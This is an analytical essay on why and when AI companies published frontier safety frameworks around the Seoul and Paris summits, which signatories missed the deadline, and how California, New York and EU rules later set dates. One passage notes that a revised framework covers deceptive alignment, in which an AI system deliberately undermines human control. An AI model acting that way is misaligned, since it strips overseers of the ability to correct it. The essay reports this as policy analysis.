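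Google was also releasing products at the time. AP's *Seoul AI summit opens with companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI* noted that the summit came as all three companies were rolling out new versions of their models, and Lue's post mentioned the recent AlphaFold 3 and Project Astra, a prototype assistant. The launches may have influenced the framework's date, since Google may have wanted a safety announcement to go with them, but they would not have required a framework. It was also an odd choice for that purpose, because Dragan and colleagues stressed that it dealt with risks existing models did not pose, and they did not present it as a condition for releasing any of them.

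### Whether Google DeepMind rushed

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, hoped in his first post on the framework, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, that Google DeepMind "was rushing to get something out" before Seoul and would share something stronger soon. In a longer critique, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, Stein-Perlman (2024) complained that the document often used "aim" but never "commit". He again suggested that the company might have rushed, and said he had heard that its safety team had better and more detailed plans.

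The lack of commitments is poor evidence of haste because Google DeepMind's staff have consistently described it as deliberate. One of them replied to Stein-Perlman that the company preferred to "try it out for a while" with the science at an early stage. The safety team acknowledged in its August 2024 summary of its work, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, that the framework contained no commitments, and gave the same explanation. Shah argued in 2025 that the soft wording accurately described what Google was going to do. They were defending their own work, but the explanation is plausible for a large company with cautious lawyers.

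A more telling gap is that the framework did not match protections to its thresholds. Google DeepMind listed preparing such plans in advance as a core part of responsible capability scaling, but left them to future versions. It was still working on them in August and did not recommend security levels for its thresholds until February 2025, so it probably did not cut a finished section to meet the summit date. The summit is a fairly good explanation for why it chose to publish without the plans rather than wait.

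Small mistakes in the document may be signs of a hurried final edit, but at most they suggest that Google DeepMind brought forward the release of a text it was already writing. The document did not make clear whether "deployment" included use inside the company, although Stein-Perlman had advised a senior member of staff to clarify this two weeks earlier. A staff member attributed another ambiguity, about testing models after release, to "poor wording on our part". One sentence, about whom the company would alert and about what, is not quite grammatical. Unhurried documents contain mistakes like these too, and the acknowledgements name 41 people, so Google DeepMind can hardly have produced the whole text in the few weeks before Seoul.

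## The Seoul pledge and the publications of February 2025

Meta, G42 and Cohere published their first frameworks between 3 and 11 February 2025, and Microsoft and Amazon released theirs at about the same time. All five had promised to publish one by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February, and mentioned that promise in the framework or its announcement. Google DeepMind revised its framework in the same period but gave a different reason. OpenAI published a progress report instead and put off its revision until later in the year.

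### What the companies promised

In the Seoul pledge, the companies agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", according to the text kept by Emerging Technology Observatory. The pledge gave no date, and the British government expected only that the summit would take place in early 2025. France then chose 10 and 11 February, which gave the companies 265 days from the pledge to the opening. The deadline therefore depended on the French government's calendar and had no particular connection to any company's product launches or internal reviews.

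A pledge to publish "by" a two-day summit could mean before it opens or before it ends. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release that accompanied the pledge, supports the first reading because it promised publication "ahead of" the summit. The distinction matters for one company, whose announcement came out on the summit's second day.

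The pledge required each company's framework to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them and give examples. The company also had to describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds and the steps it would take if a model crossed one. If no safeguard was good enough, it pledged not to develop or deploy the model.

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer with a biology exam, would have met some of these terms because it had a threshold, safeguards and a rule for stopping. It would still have needed to explain why it chose a doubling of the exam score rather than, say, a 50 per cent increase, and to give an example of a situation it would find intolerable. Signatories also pledged to seek input on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate.

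The pledge also let companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They could change their approach as the science developed if they publicly explained the change.

Three of the first sixteen signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, already had frameworks. The exemption for such companies appears in the UK Government's press release but not in the pledge itself, where it is hardly necessary because a framework published in 2023 already meets the February 2025 deadline. The other thirteen companies still had to write one: Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Samsung, Naver, China's Zhipu AI, and two from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

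OpenAI evidently thought it had already done its part. In the same press release, its vice-president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, welcomed the pledge as a way of spreading practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, looked forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" in France. So at least one company without a framework understood from the start that it should have something to show in Paris, but after the summit METR still listed Inflection among the signatories without one.

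The four later signatories were NVIDIA, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. The British government added their names to the official page on 7 February, three days before the summit, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported them the same day. If they had only just signed, they had almost no time to write a framework before the deadline, though Magic already had one.

The pledge sets no penalty for missing the deadline and appoints no one to judge whether a document is good enough. Companies also had some reason to think that breaking a promise would have few consequences. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, and Politico had reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the British government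 that access. The government told Computer Weekly that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

The main consequence of missing the deadline was probably embarrassment. It is easy to check whether a company has put a document on its website, and much harder to check whether it has given officials adequate access to a model. This may be why companies kept the promise to publish better than the promise on testing.

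### Frameworks and revisions from Seoul to Paris

The table shows the number of days to the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. It leaves out NVIDIA, a signatory whose framework missed the deadline.

| Company | Publication date | Days before the opening | Type | Reason stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | Mid-2024, day unconfirmed | Roughly seven or eight months | First framework | Not established |
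| Magic | Mid-2024, day unconfirmed | Roughly seven or eight months | First framework | Not established |
| Anthropic | 15 October 2024 | 118 | Revision | Not established |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 7 | First framework | In line with its Seoul commitment |
| Google DeepMind | 4 February 2025 | 6 | Revision (version 2.0) | Research, and experience of using version 1.0 |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | 4 | First framework | Reinforces its commitment to the Seoul pledge and the Bletchley Declaration |
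| Amazon | Probably 9 February 2025 or soon after | 1 at most | First framework | Consistent with its endorsement of the Seoul pledge |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 at the latest | 1 after, at the latest | First framework | Part of several industry commitments, including Seoul |
| Microsoft | February 2025, day unconfirmed | Unknown | First framework | "Has its genesis in" the Seoul pledge |
| xAI | February 2025, day unconfirmed | Unknown | First framework (draft) | Not established |

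The dates for Google DeepMind and G42 are firm because each company dated its own announcement. Meta's date is nearly as firm. The AGORA archive and METR's index both date Meta's framework to 3 February, but AGORA's copy is labelled "Version 1.1", which the Future of Life Institute dates to July 2025. AGORA has probably attached the first version's date to a later text.

Microsoft printed only "February 2025" on its framework. Amazon's has no date, but its file name ends in "2-7-final-2-9". If those are American dates, Amazon seems to have had a final draft on Friday 7 February and was still changing it on Sunday 9 February, the day before world leaders began meeting in Paris. Amazon may have published the framework a little later, since the file name shows only when people worked on it.

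Cohere (2025) announced its framework in a post dated 11 February, the summit's second day, which was a day late if "by" is read strictly. But the document may have gone online before the post, because Cohere wrote that it "has published" the framework, whereas Meta, Google DeepMind and G42 wrote "today" in their announcements. The xAI file that METR linked to has 20 February in its name, nine days after the summit closed, although an earlier copy may have been available.

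The three dates from 2024 are less certain than those for Meta, Google DeepMind and G42, but precision matters less for them. METR's March 2025 comparison lists Magic and Naver between Google DeepMind and Meta, which fits publication in mid-2024. Even if the date for Anthropic's revision were wrong by a month, it would still be far from the summit date.

Of the thirteen signatories that owed a framework in May 2024, only Naver published one before February 2025. Meta was next and took 258 of the 265 days available. This timing is common when people work to a deadline. It is harder to explain if each company published when its own work was ready, because companies that differ greatly in size, country and business would have had to finish at nearly the same time.

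Magic is an exception, because it had a framework months before its name appeared on the official list of signatories. It may have signed privately much earlier, or known that larger companies were about to publish. But on the public record, Magic, like Anthropic in 2023, wrote a framework without having promised one, so a small company could produce such a document without the pledge.

### Reasons the companies gave

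Microsoft gave the pledge the most credit. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) states in the opening paragraph that it "has its genesis in" the commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other companies made in May 2024. This is evidence that the pledge affected whether Microsoft wrote a framework, as well as when it published one.

Microsoft's history makes the claim believable. In its 2023 reply to the British government, the company had relied on OpenAI's unfinished policy. The Seoul pledge called for a framework from every signatory, and OpenAI's could not easily cover both companies.

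The pledge probably explains why Microsoft wrote its own public framework, but the company's work with OpenAI explains much of the content. Microsoft rates a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, applies safeguards, and then rates them again. It aims to release the model only if the second rating is medium or lower. OpenAI's beta framework used the same four levels and the same limit for release, and the two companies already shared a Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft added a less intensive first stage, in which it screens its most advanced models with general tests of skills such as reasoning and software engineering. Any model whose initial training used more than 10^26 computing operations gets this screening automatically, and only models that show frontier capabilities go on to the deeper assessment.

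Microsoft may also have finished its framework in a hurry. Three sentences about security appear twice within about a page, almost word for word. This is slight evidence, because people also overlook repeated passages in documents without deadlines.

Meta was nearly as direct, writing in *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), which announced its framework, that it was sharing the document "in line with the commitment we made" in Seoul. The framework itself (Meta, 2025) uses a similar phrase at the start and covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The same eleven words appear in the pledge's definition of frontier AI. Meta's staff probably consulted the pledge while writing the framework, which is better evidence of its influence than a mention in a press release.

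Meta also seemed unlikely to publish a framework unprompted, since its reply to the British request in 2023 had been among the weakest. But it found a use for the framework beyond keeping its promise. In much of the announcement, Meta argued for releasing model weights openly, which it called "essential for cementing America's position" in technology, and in the framework it wrote that it intended to keep doing so. Meta faced criticism for giving its models away, so it might have wanted such a document even without the pledge, though it had gone without one for a long time.

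Amazon used weaker wording, calling its framework "consistent with" its endorsement of the pledge after first tracing it to one of the company's leadership principles, about the responsibility that comes with success and scale. This wording leaves open whether the pledge influenced the framework. But Amazon referred to Seoul in the first paragraph, with a footnote linking to the official text, and it had no such policy in 2023 either.

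G42 (2025) listed its signing of the pledge first among the highlights of its press release, and wrote that the framework reinforced its commitment to both the pledge and the Bletchley Declaration. The mention of the declaration adds little, because the declaration was an agreement between countries and the Bletchley summit had set no deadline for frameworks. G42 also had a commercial reason to publish. It presented itself as one of the first AI companies in the Middle East to have a comprehensive framework, and used the release to launch a public leaderboard of models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

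In its post, Cohere described its framework as "part of several industry commitments", including those from Seoul. In the framework's introduction, however, Cohere (2025) cited business customers who expect suppliers to meet high standards of safety and security. The Seoul pledge is about severe risks from frontier models, but Cohere wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks". Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had expressed a similar view in May 2024, when he welcomed the pledge but listed misinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns.

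This mismatch is some evidence that the pledge had an effect. A company that wanted only to reassure banks and hospitals could have published a security guide at any time, without calling it a "Frontier Model Framework". Cohere seems to have fitted material about its existing business into the kind of document it had promised. If so, the pledge affected the document's title and date, and perhaps whether it existed at all, but had little influence on which risks the company thinks matter.

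If the only alternative were silence, companies would gain from mentioning a promise they had kept and lose nothing, so their statements would be weak evidence. But a company can also gain from presenting safety work as its own idea, as Anthropic did in 2023 when it hoped to start a "race to the top". Microsoft gave up some of that credit by tracing its framework to a pledge organised by governments, so I would trust its statement more than the looser ones from Amazon and G42.

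The main rival explanation is the European Union's code of practice, whose draft also called for companies to adopt frameworks. Meta, Google DeepMind, G42 and Cohere did not mention the code in their announcements, perhaps because a company lobbying over a draft has little to gain by appearing to comply early. The code was a plausible reason to have a framework ready in 2025, but it gave companies no reason to publish in the week before the Paris summit rather than a month or two later.

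### Google DeepMind's revision

Google DeepMind had no outstanding promise to keep, and it did not cite one as the reason for its update. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes the company's work with outside experts and its experience of using the first version, and says it is publishing the new version "as a result of this work". The Seoul pledge appears only in the conclusion, where the company calls it an important step towards common standards and hopes the update will contribute to further progress.

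The framework itself also suggests this, because the Seoul pledge is not among the documents that Google DeepMind said had informed it. A footnote lists the British guidance of 2023, pages from METR, Anthropic and OpenAI, and a paper by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on the components of frameworks.

The changes in version 2.0 give mixed evidence about its purpose. The pledge asked companies to explain how they would choose and apply safeguards. The new security recommendations brought the framework closer to this, but Google DeepMind had been planning them anyway. The new version also covered a risk that the pledge does not mention, deceptive alignment, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

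Version 2.0 fell short of the pledge's strictest commitment, which was not to develop or deploy a model at all if the signatories could not reduce its risks enough. Google DeepMind wrote that its response "may involve" putting a model on hold, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If the company had revised its framework mainly to satisfy the pledge, it would probably have addressed this gap first.

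The summit could still have influenced the date. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that the company had announced the update ahead of the Paris summit, but did not report that this was the reason. Google DeepMind had similarly connected version 1.0 with the Seoul summit, and publishing just before two consecutive summits suggests a link more strongly than doing so once. But the company had set a target of "early 2025" for putting the framework into practice, so a revision would have been due at about this time even without a summit.

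### OpenAI's progress update

OpenAI wrote that it had prepared *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* "ahead of the Paris AI ..." to show its progress on the promises it had made at Bletchley and Seoul. The document's file name includes the date 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened.

Most of the update describes work that OpenAI had already done or announced. It covers outside testing, security, reports on new models and agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes. OpenAI also summarised the December 2023 version of its framework and said it was "actively working on a revised version" for publication later in the year. The revision would refine the thresholds and safeguards based on testing and expert feedback over the past year.

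Unlike Meta and Microsoft, which had to publish a first framework or break their pledge, OpenAI had already met the deadline with its 2023 framework. It was working on a revision but did not rush to publish it, and the summit prompted only a progress report.

Anthropic also fits this pattern, since it revised its framework almost four months before the Paris summit. Of the three companies that had already published frameworks when they made the Seoul pledge, one published a revision in the fortnight before the summit and two did not. Three companies is a very small sample, but if companies had released frameworks simply because the summit was a good occasion for publicity, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had as much reason as any to release something that week.

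OpenAI may have wanted to publish its revision before Paris and been unable to finish it. The update does not establish whether this happened, but it does show that OpenAI was willing to go to the summit with a document more than a year old and to tell governments so.

### Help with the drafting

In August 2024, almost six months before the deadline, METR published a comparison of the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It identified nine components that all three shared, including capability thresholds and plans for updating the document. Signatories that had never written a framework could have used these more or less as a checklist.

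METR also advised some companies directly. Amazon thanked it for feedback during the framework's development, and G42 credited both METR and SaferAI, another organisation that works on AI risk, with helping to shape its framework. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, also gave advice. OpenAI says that Meta and Amazon joined the forum later.

The British government's AI Safety Institute also produced a guide to writing effective frameworks, *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It dates from early 2025, too late to influence much of the drafting unless companies had seen earlier versions.

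This help makes it harder to credit the pledge, because METR had been promoting frameworks since 2023 and Anthropic had adopted the idea without a pledge. METR might eventually have persuaded Amazon and G42 too, but its idea had been public for well over a year by February 2025, and neither company published anything until days before the deadline. The advice probably made the frameworks easier to write and more alike, while the pledge gave companies a reason to finish them.

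Outside advice is also evidence that companies did not improvise the documents in the last week. Amazon's file name suggests that the company made changes up to the Sunday before the summit, but a company that had time to consult METR must have had a draft well before then. The deadline seems to have influenced when companies finished their documents more than when they started them.

### A forecast from 3 February

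On the day Meta published its framework, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch predicted that several more would follow within a week. He expected companies to try to look as if they were meeting their Seoul commitments before the Paris deadline.

Stein-Perlman was right, although the uncertain dates make it hard to say by how much. Google DeepMind's revision came out the next day and G42's framework two days after that. Amazon's probably followed within the week, and Microsoft's may have. Cohere's post missed the week by a day. Only G42's counts if we require a first framework with a confirmed date, but the more natural reading includes revisions and probable dates, which gives at least three. Meta's framework doesn't count because Stein-Perlman already knew about it.

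A forecast like this is better evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards. Anyone looking back at a group of publication dates can choose which event to compare them with, how many days count as close, and which documents to include. With enough events to choose from, almost any group of dates will be near one of them. If the frameworks had appeared in the third week of January, for example, it would have been easy to connect them with the change of American president, and if they had appeared in March, somebody might have credited the European code.

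Stein-Perlman could not adjust his choices in this way, because he named the event, the kind of document and the period before he knew the result. He could have been wrong, since the pledge had no penalty and companies had reportedly been slow to keep their promise on testing. If nobody else had published that week, his explanation would have looked much weaker.

The forecast is a limited test of Stein-Perlman's explanation. "Several" is vague, and he followed these companies closely enough that he may have heard about particular documents in advance. If so, he was partly reporting what he knew, and the result is weaker evidence for his explanation. He was also predicting motive, and publication dates cannot show whether a company wanted to keep its promise or only to appear to have kept it.

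More importantly, the forecast cannot show whether the summit affected only when companies published frameworks or whether they published them at all. Someone who believed that Amazon and Microsoft would have published frameworks in 2025 anyway, and that the summit only determined the week, would have made the same prediction. Microsoft's statement about the "genesis" of its framework and the long silence of companies such as Meta before they made the pledge are better evidence of whether the frameworks would have existed without it.

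## Signatories that missed the Paris deadline

Between ten and thirteen of the twenty signatories had no finished framework online when the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. The count is uncertain because Amazon, Cohere and Microsoft published at about that time and may have been slightly late.

| Published by the opening | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Naver, Magic, Meta, G42 | 7 |
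| A framework, though possibly a little late | Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft | 3 |
| A draft | xAI | 1 |
| A document on another subject | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Nothing | NVIDIA, 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 7 |

OpenAI's framework was still marked "Beta", but it arguably belongs with the finished ones because the company was using it. According to METR, OpenAI had rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models against the framework's risk levels. The placement of the IBM and Samsung documents is also debatable because their dates are unconfirmed, and they may have come out after the summit.

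### How the count depends on the rule

| Rule | Signatories that met the deadline | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finished framework, certainly public before the opening | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Finished framework, giving the three uncertain cases the benefit of the doubt | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| The same, but only if it sets capability thresholds | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Finished framework or draft | 11 of 20 | 55% |
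| Any document about AI safety | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Finished framework or draft, original sixteen signatories only | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| Finished framework or draft, only companies that still owed one in May 2024 | 7 of 13 | 54% |

The last rule is the most useful for judging what the pledge achieved. It leaves out Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose earlier frameworks make the pledge look more effective than it was. It also leaves out the four later signatories, most of which may have had only days to write a framework. Of the thirteen companies that promised a new framework in May 2024, about half had produced one nine months later. Only Naver, Meta and G42 are certain to have done so before the summit opened.

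### xAI's draft and its missed deadline

xAI (2025) put the date 10 February in the file name of its first draft, so the draft probably went online on the day the summit opened. In it, the company planned to release an updated version "within three months", which made the next version due by 10 May.

The eight-page draft applied only to "future models not currently in development" and set no actual thresholds. For a test of practical laboratory skills in virology, xAI wrote the limit as "X%", gave 15 per cent as an example, and noted that the best models already scored 35.4 per cent. Five other tests of dangerous knowledge or hacking ability had similar placeholders. xAI intended to choose the tests and set the limits in a future version.

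The pledge called for thresholds, so xAI left out the central part of what it had promised by publishing a draft with placeholders in their place. The placeholders are also good evidence that the deadline affected the publication date, because a company with no date to meet has little reason to publish a framework before choosing the numbers. The draft does not mention the pledge, however, so the evidence for the connection is its date and unfinished state.

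Ten days later, xAI (2025) replaced the draft with a nearly identical one. The main change let its Grok models answer otherwise restricted requests if the information was easy to find, for example through an internet search. The company again promised an update within three months, which would move the due date to 20 May if the three months restarted with the new draft.

*xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported on 14 May that xAI had missed the 10 May deadline, citing the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. A TechCrunch article quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* reported the same. Both reports said the draft was released at the "AI Seoul Summit" in February, but that month's summit was in Paris. If the second draft moved the deadline to 20 May, the reports were slightly early, but xAI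 missed that date as well.

The final version of xAI's framework is dated 20 August 2025, 102 days after the first due date and 191 days after the summit opened. xAI had already released Grok 4 in July. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says that the model launched with "no meaningful safety guardrails" and that xAI published its first model card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, along with the framework.

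In the final version, xAI (2025) covered its existing models and set two numerical limits. Models had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on MASK, which tests honesty under pressure. xAI kept the MASK limit from the draft, where it was an example, but removed the draft's six example limits on dangerous knowledge and hacking ability.

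xAI also weakened some of its promises. In its February draft, it wrote that if it learned of an imminent catastrophe it "would immediately notify" the police, and that it "would" shut down a system that made one materially more likely. In August it wrote that it "may" do these things. AI Lab Watch considered the loss of the draft's thresholds the biggest change. That is a little harsh, because those thresholds were only examples, while the August limit on answers at least applies to a model in use. Still, the August document was clearly no stricter than the draft, despite the six extra months.

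Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that xAI violated its framework soon after publishing it, when it released Grok Code Fast 1. In a survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked signatories separately whether they had published a framework and how far they had implemented it.

No summit was held near 20 August, and the framework's introduction does not explain the date. One possible reason is the launch of Grok 4, since critics had noticed the missing safeguards and xAI released the framework with the model card. Another is European regulation, since the EU published the final text of its code of practice on 10 July. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

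The law more clearly influenced xAI's later revisions. On 30 December 2025, two days before California's law took effect, xAI (2025) issued a version that it said complied with that law. The next version, which took effect on 30 June 2026, uses the European code's terminology (xAI, 2026).

### NVIDIA, IBM and Samsung

NVIDIA published its framework after the summit, probably by May 2025. One version of METR's list places NVIDIA among the companies without a published framework. A later version includes NVIDIA's document but still marks xAI's as a draft, and by May there were twelve published frameworks, including NVIDIA's. The current copy, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), is marked "Applicable from August 2025". That must be the date of a revision or the date it took effect, because METR had already listed the document by then.

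Simkin and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA was not developing any frontier models. They defined these as models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, whereas the pledge also covers models that match them. NVIDIA assigns each product to one of five risk categories based on its capabilities, where customers will use it and how independently it acts. A frontier model would automatically fall into the top category and need approval from an independent committee. NVIDIA published this procedure despite saying it had no such models in development, which suggests that it felt some obligation to publish even after missing the deadline.

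IBM and Samsung also responded, but on other subjects. METR describes IBM's document as a summary of its existing governance practices and Samsung's as a framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or other device instead of in a data centre.

IBM and Samsung may have thought that a pledge about frontier models required little of them because they weren't building any. That would reasonably explain a short framework, and NVIDIA gave much the same explanation, but it is a weaker excuse for having none, since both companies had agreed to publish one. METR's later list describes their documents in the same words, so neither company seems to have replaced its document with a framework by then. IBM did sign the European code.

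### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker lists a letter grade for each of the original sixteen signatories and whether the company had publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge by 10 February. The grades reflect the quality of the policies as well as their existence, so they depend partly on the graders' opinions.

On 19 February, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen signatories had not fully met the pledge. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and six companies an F. It criticised vague risk thresholds throughout the industry, including at OpenAI and Microsoft, but credited several companies with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons.

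*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, divides the Tracker's results differently. The ITU counted six companies that had met the commitments in full, four that had met them in part and six that had fallen short. These figures fit the publication record well, since ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework or draft. The other six, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, are probably the ones that received an F.

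Under the Tracker's stricter test, only 38 per cent of the original signatories kept their promise. Meta, for example, published its framework a week before the summit and met the deadline by any ordinary reading, but The Midas Project still listed it among the companies that had not fulfilled every part of the pledge.

### The governments' silence

The British, South Korean and French governments do not appear to have publicly criticised any company for missing the deadline. When the four later signatories appeared on the official page, MLex asked the British technology ministry for comment and received no reply. The last recorded change to the UK Government's page for the pledge added those four names, and the page does not report which companies had published frameworks.

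This left the checking to outsiders. The ITU took its compliance figures from a small American non-profit, presumably because no government had produced any.

Governments that rely on companies to give their testers voluntary access may have stayed quiet partly to avoid embarrassing those companies. The first version of xAI's model card for Grok 4 mentioned testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, although AI Lab Watch noticed that xAI removed the reference within two days.

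### The six companies with nothing

As of December 2025, METR still listed no framework from 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. None of the six appears to have published one by the New Delhi summit in February 2026 or by December 2026, though the evidence for recent months is limited.

Mistral is the most surprising case because its home country hosted the Paris summit. If public attention at a summit were enough to make a company produce a framework, Mistral should have been among the first to publish.

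Mistral later signed the European code of practice. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) says the final code commits companies to having a framework in place before they put a model on the market. A company can give that framework to European regulators without publishing it, so Mistral may have an unpublished framework, which would not fulfil the Seoul pledge.

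In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Mistral a failing grade in its safety index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI also failed, although it had already published several versions of its framework.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, but the listing did not lead it to publish a framework, though going public might be expected to encourage a company to explain how it manages its risks. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, describes Zhipu as the first major Chinese AI developer to go public.

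The second occasion was the release of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu held back the model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. This is close to what a framework is supposed to make a company do. But without one, nobody outside Zhipu could know in advance which test results would delay a release, or for how long.

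Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, also signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Chinese regulators already required assessments before the release of public-facing services, mainly to control content. A Chinese company could therefore have regarded the Seoul pledge as less important than its own government's expectations.

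In July 2025, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework for other developers to copy. It has "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risks in areas such as biology and hacking. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have had a detailed Chinese template to work from since then, so a lack of guidance does not explain why they published nothing.

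Less information is available about Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute. The institute and G42 are both from the United Arab Emirates but have different records, which suggests that country alone does not explain the misses.

### Which companies kept the promise

All the original signatories had the same deadline, but the American companies were much more likely to meet it. Eight of the eleven American signatories had published a framework or draft by about the time of the summit, compared with three of the nine from other countries.

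Earlier contact with the British government was an even better predictor. Of the seven signatories that answered its 2023 request for safety policies, all but Inflection had a framework by February 2025. Only five of the other thirteen had a framework or draft by then. The companies that answered were mostly large and well known, and several had been working on the subject for years, so this does not show that the request led them to publish frameworks.

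A dated promise was not enough to make every signatory publish. The missed deadlines also make it harder to credit the pledge with all the frameworks that did appear, because the companies that kept it may already have been more inclined to write one. But Meta and Amazon had gone a long time without a framework before they signed, which is a reason not to dismiss the pledge.

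## Publication and revision dates since Paris

Since the Paris summit, deadlines for frameworks have come from laws rather than summits. In the two weeks before California's law took effect, Anthropic and xAI each published a document to comply with it. Ordinary revisions have not clustered before legal deadlines, and no company is known to have cited the New Delhi summit as its reason for publishing.

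That summit, in February 2026, ended with a nonbinding declaration and does not appear to have set a date for frameworks. The Paris Call, an international declaration on AI safety, came in November 2026, four months after the latest revision in the table below, so it cannot explain any of the revisions listed.

### What the laws require, and from when

| Law | Date | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
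| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Duty to publish a framework |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Duty to publish a framework |

The EU's dates for general-purpose AI models have not moved. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the duties have applied since August 2025 to models placed on the market from then on, but that the EU's AI Office had no power to enforce them for the first year. The EU did postpone the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which now start in December 2027 and August 2028. It did so through an amending law called the AI Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

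Companies that sign the EU's code of practice can give their frameworks to regulators without publishing them, so the European dates are a stronger reason to write or revise a framework than to publish one. METR quotes the code's rule that a company's risk levels must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. A company whose new model reaches the top level has to define a higher one, so the code could lead to a revision around a model release, when no legal deadline is near.

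California's SB 53 is the first law to require publication of frontier safety frameworks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) dates its enactment to 29 September 2025, and National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

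Such a company must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its protective measures, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses internally. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, has trained a large enough model but earned only $300 million in 2025. It has no duty to publish a framework in 2026. If it earns $600 million in 2026, the duty begins on 1 January 2027. If it then loosens its biology threshold on 3 March, it has until 2 April to publish the change. The first deadline is a fixed date, but the second depends on when Larkfield decides to revise its framework, so there is little reason to expect revisions to cluster before each new year.

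SB 53 also came too late to explain why the large developers have frameworks. The legislature found that they had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication" of frameworks as best practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry was already doing. METR's count of companies with frameworks stayed at twelve from May to December 2025, so the approaching California deadline had not led any more companies to adopt one by then.

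The law may matter more for whether frameworks continue to exist. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic argued that a legal duty stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition grows. That is plausible, but the law requires companies to have a framework and follow it, and a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change.

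Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, and the law firm Alston & Bird expected it to take effect on 19 March 2026. But Hochul had negotiated an amendment with lawmakers, which she signed on 27 March. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought the Act's thresholds into line with those in California's law, and the Act's duty to publish a framework uses the same language as California's. As of December 2026 the Act is not yet in force, but companies have known roughly what it would require for a year.

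### The revisions and the reasons given

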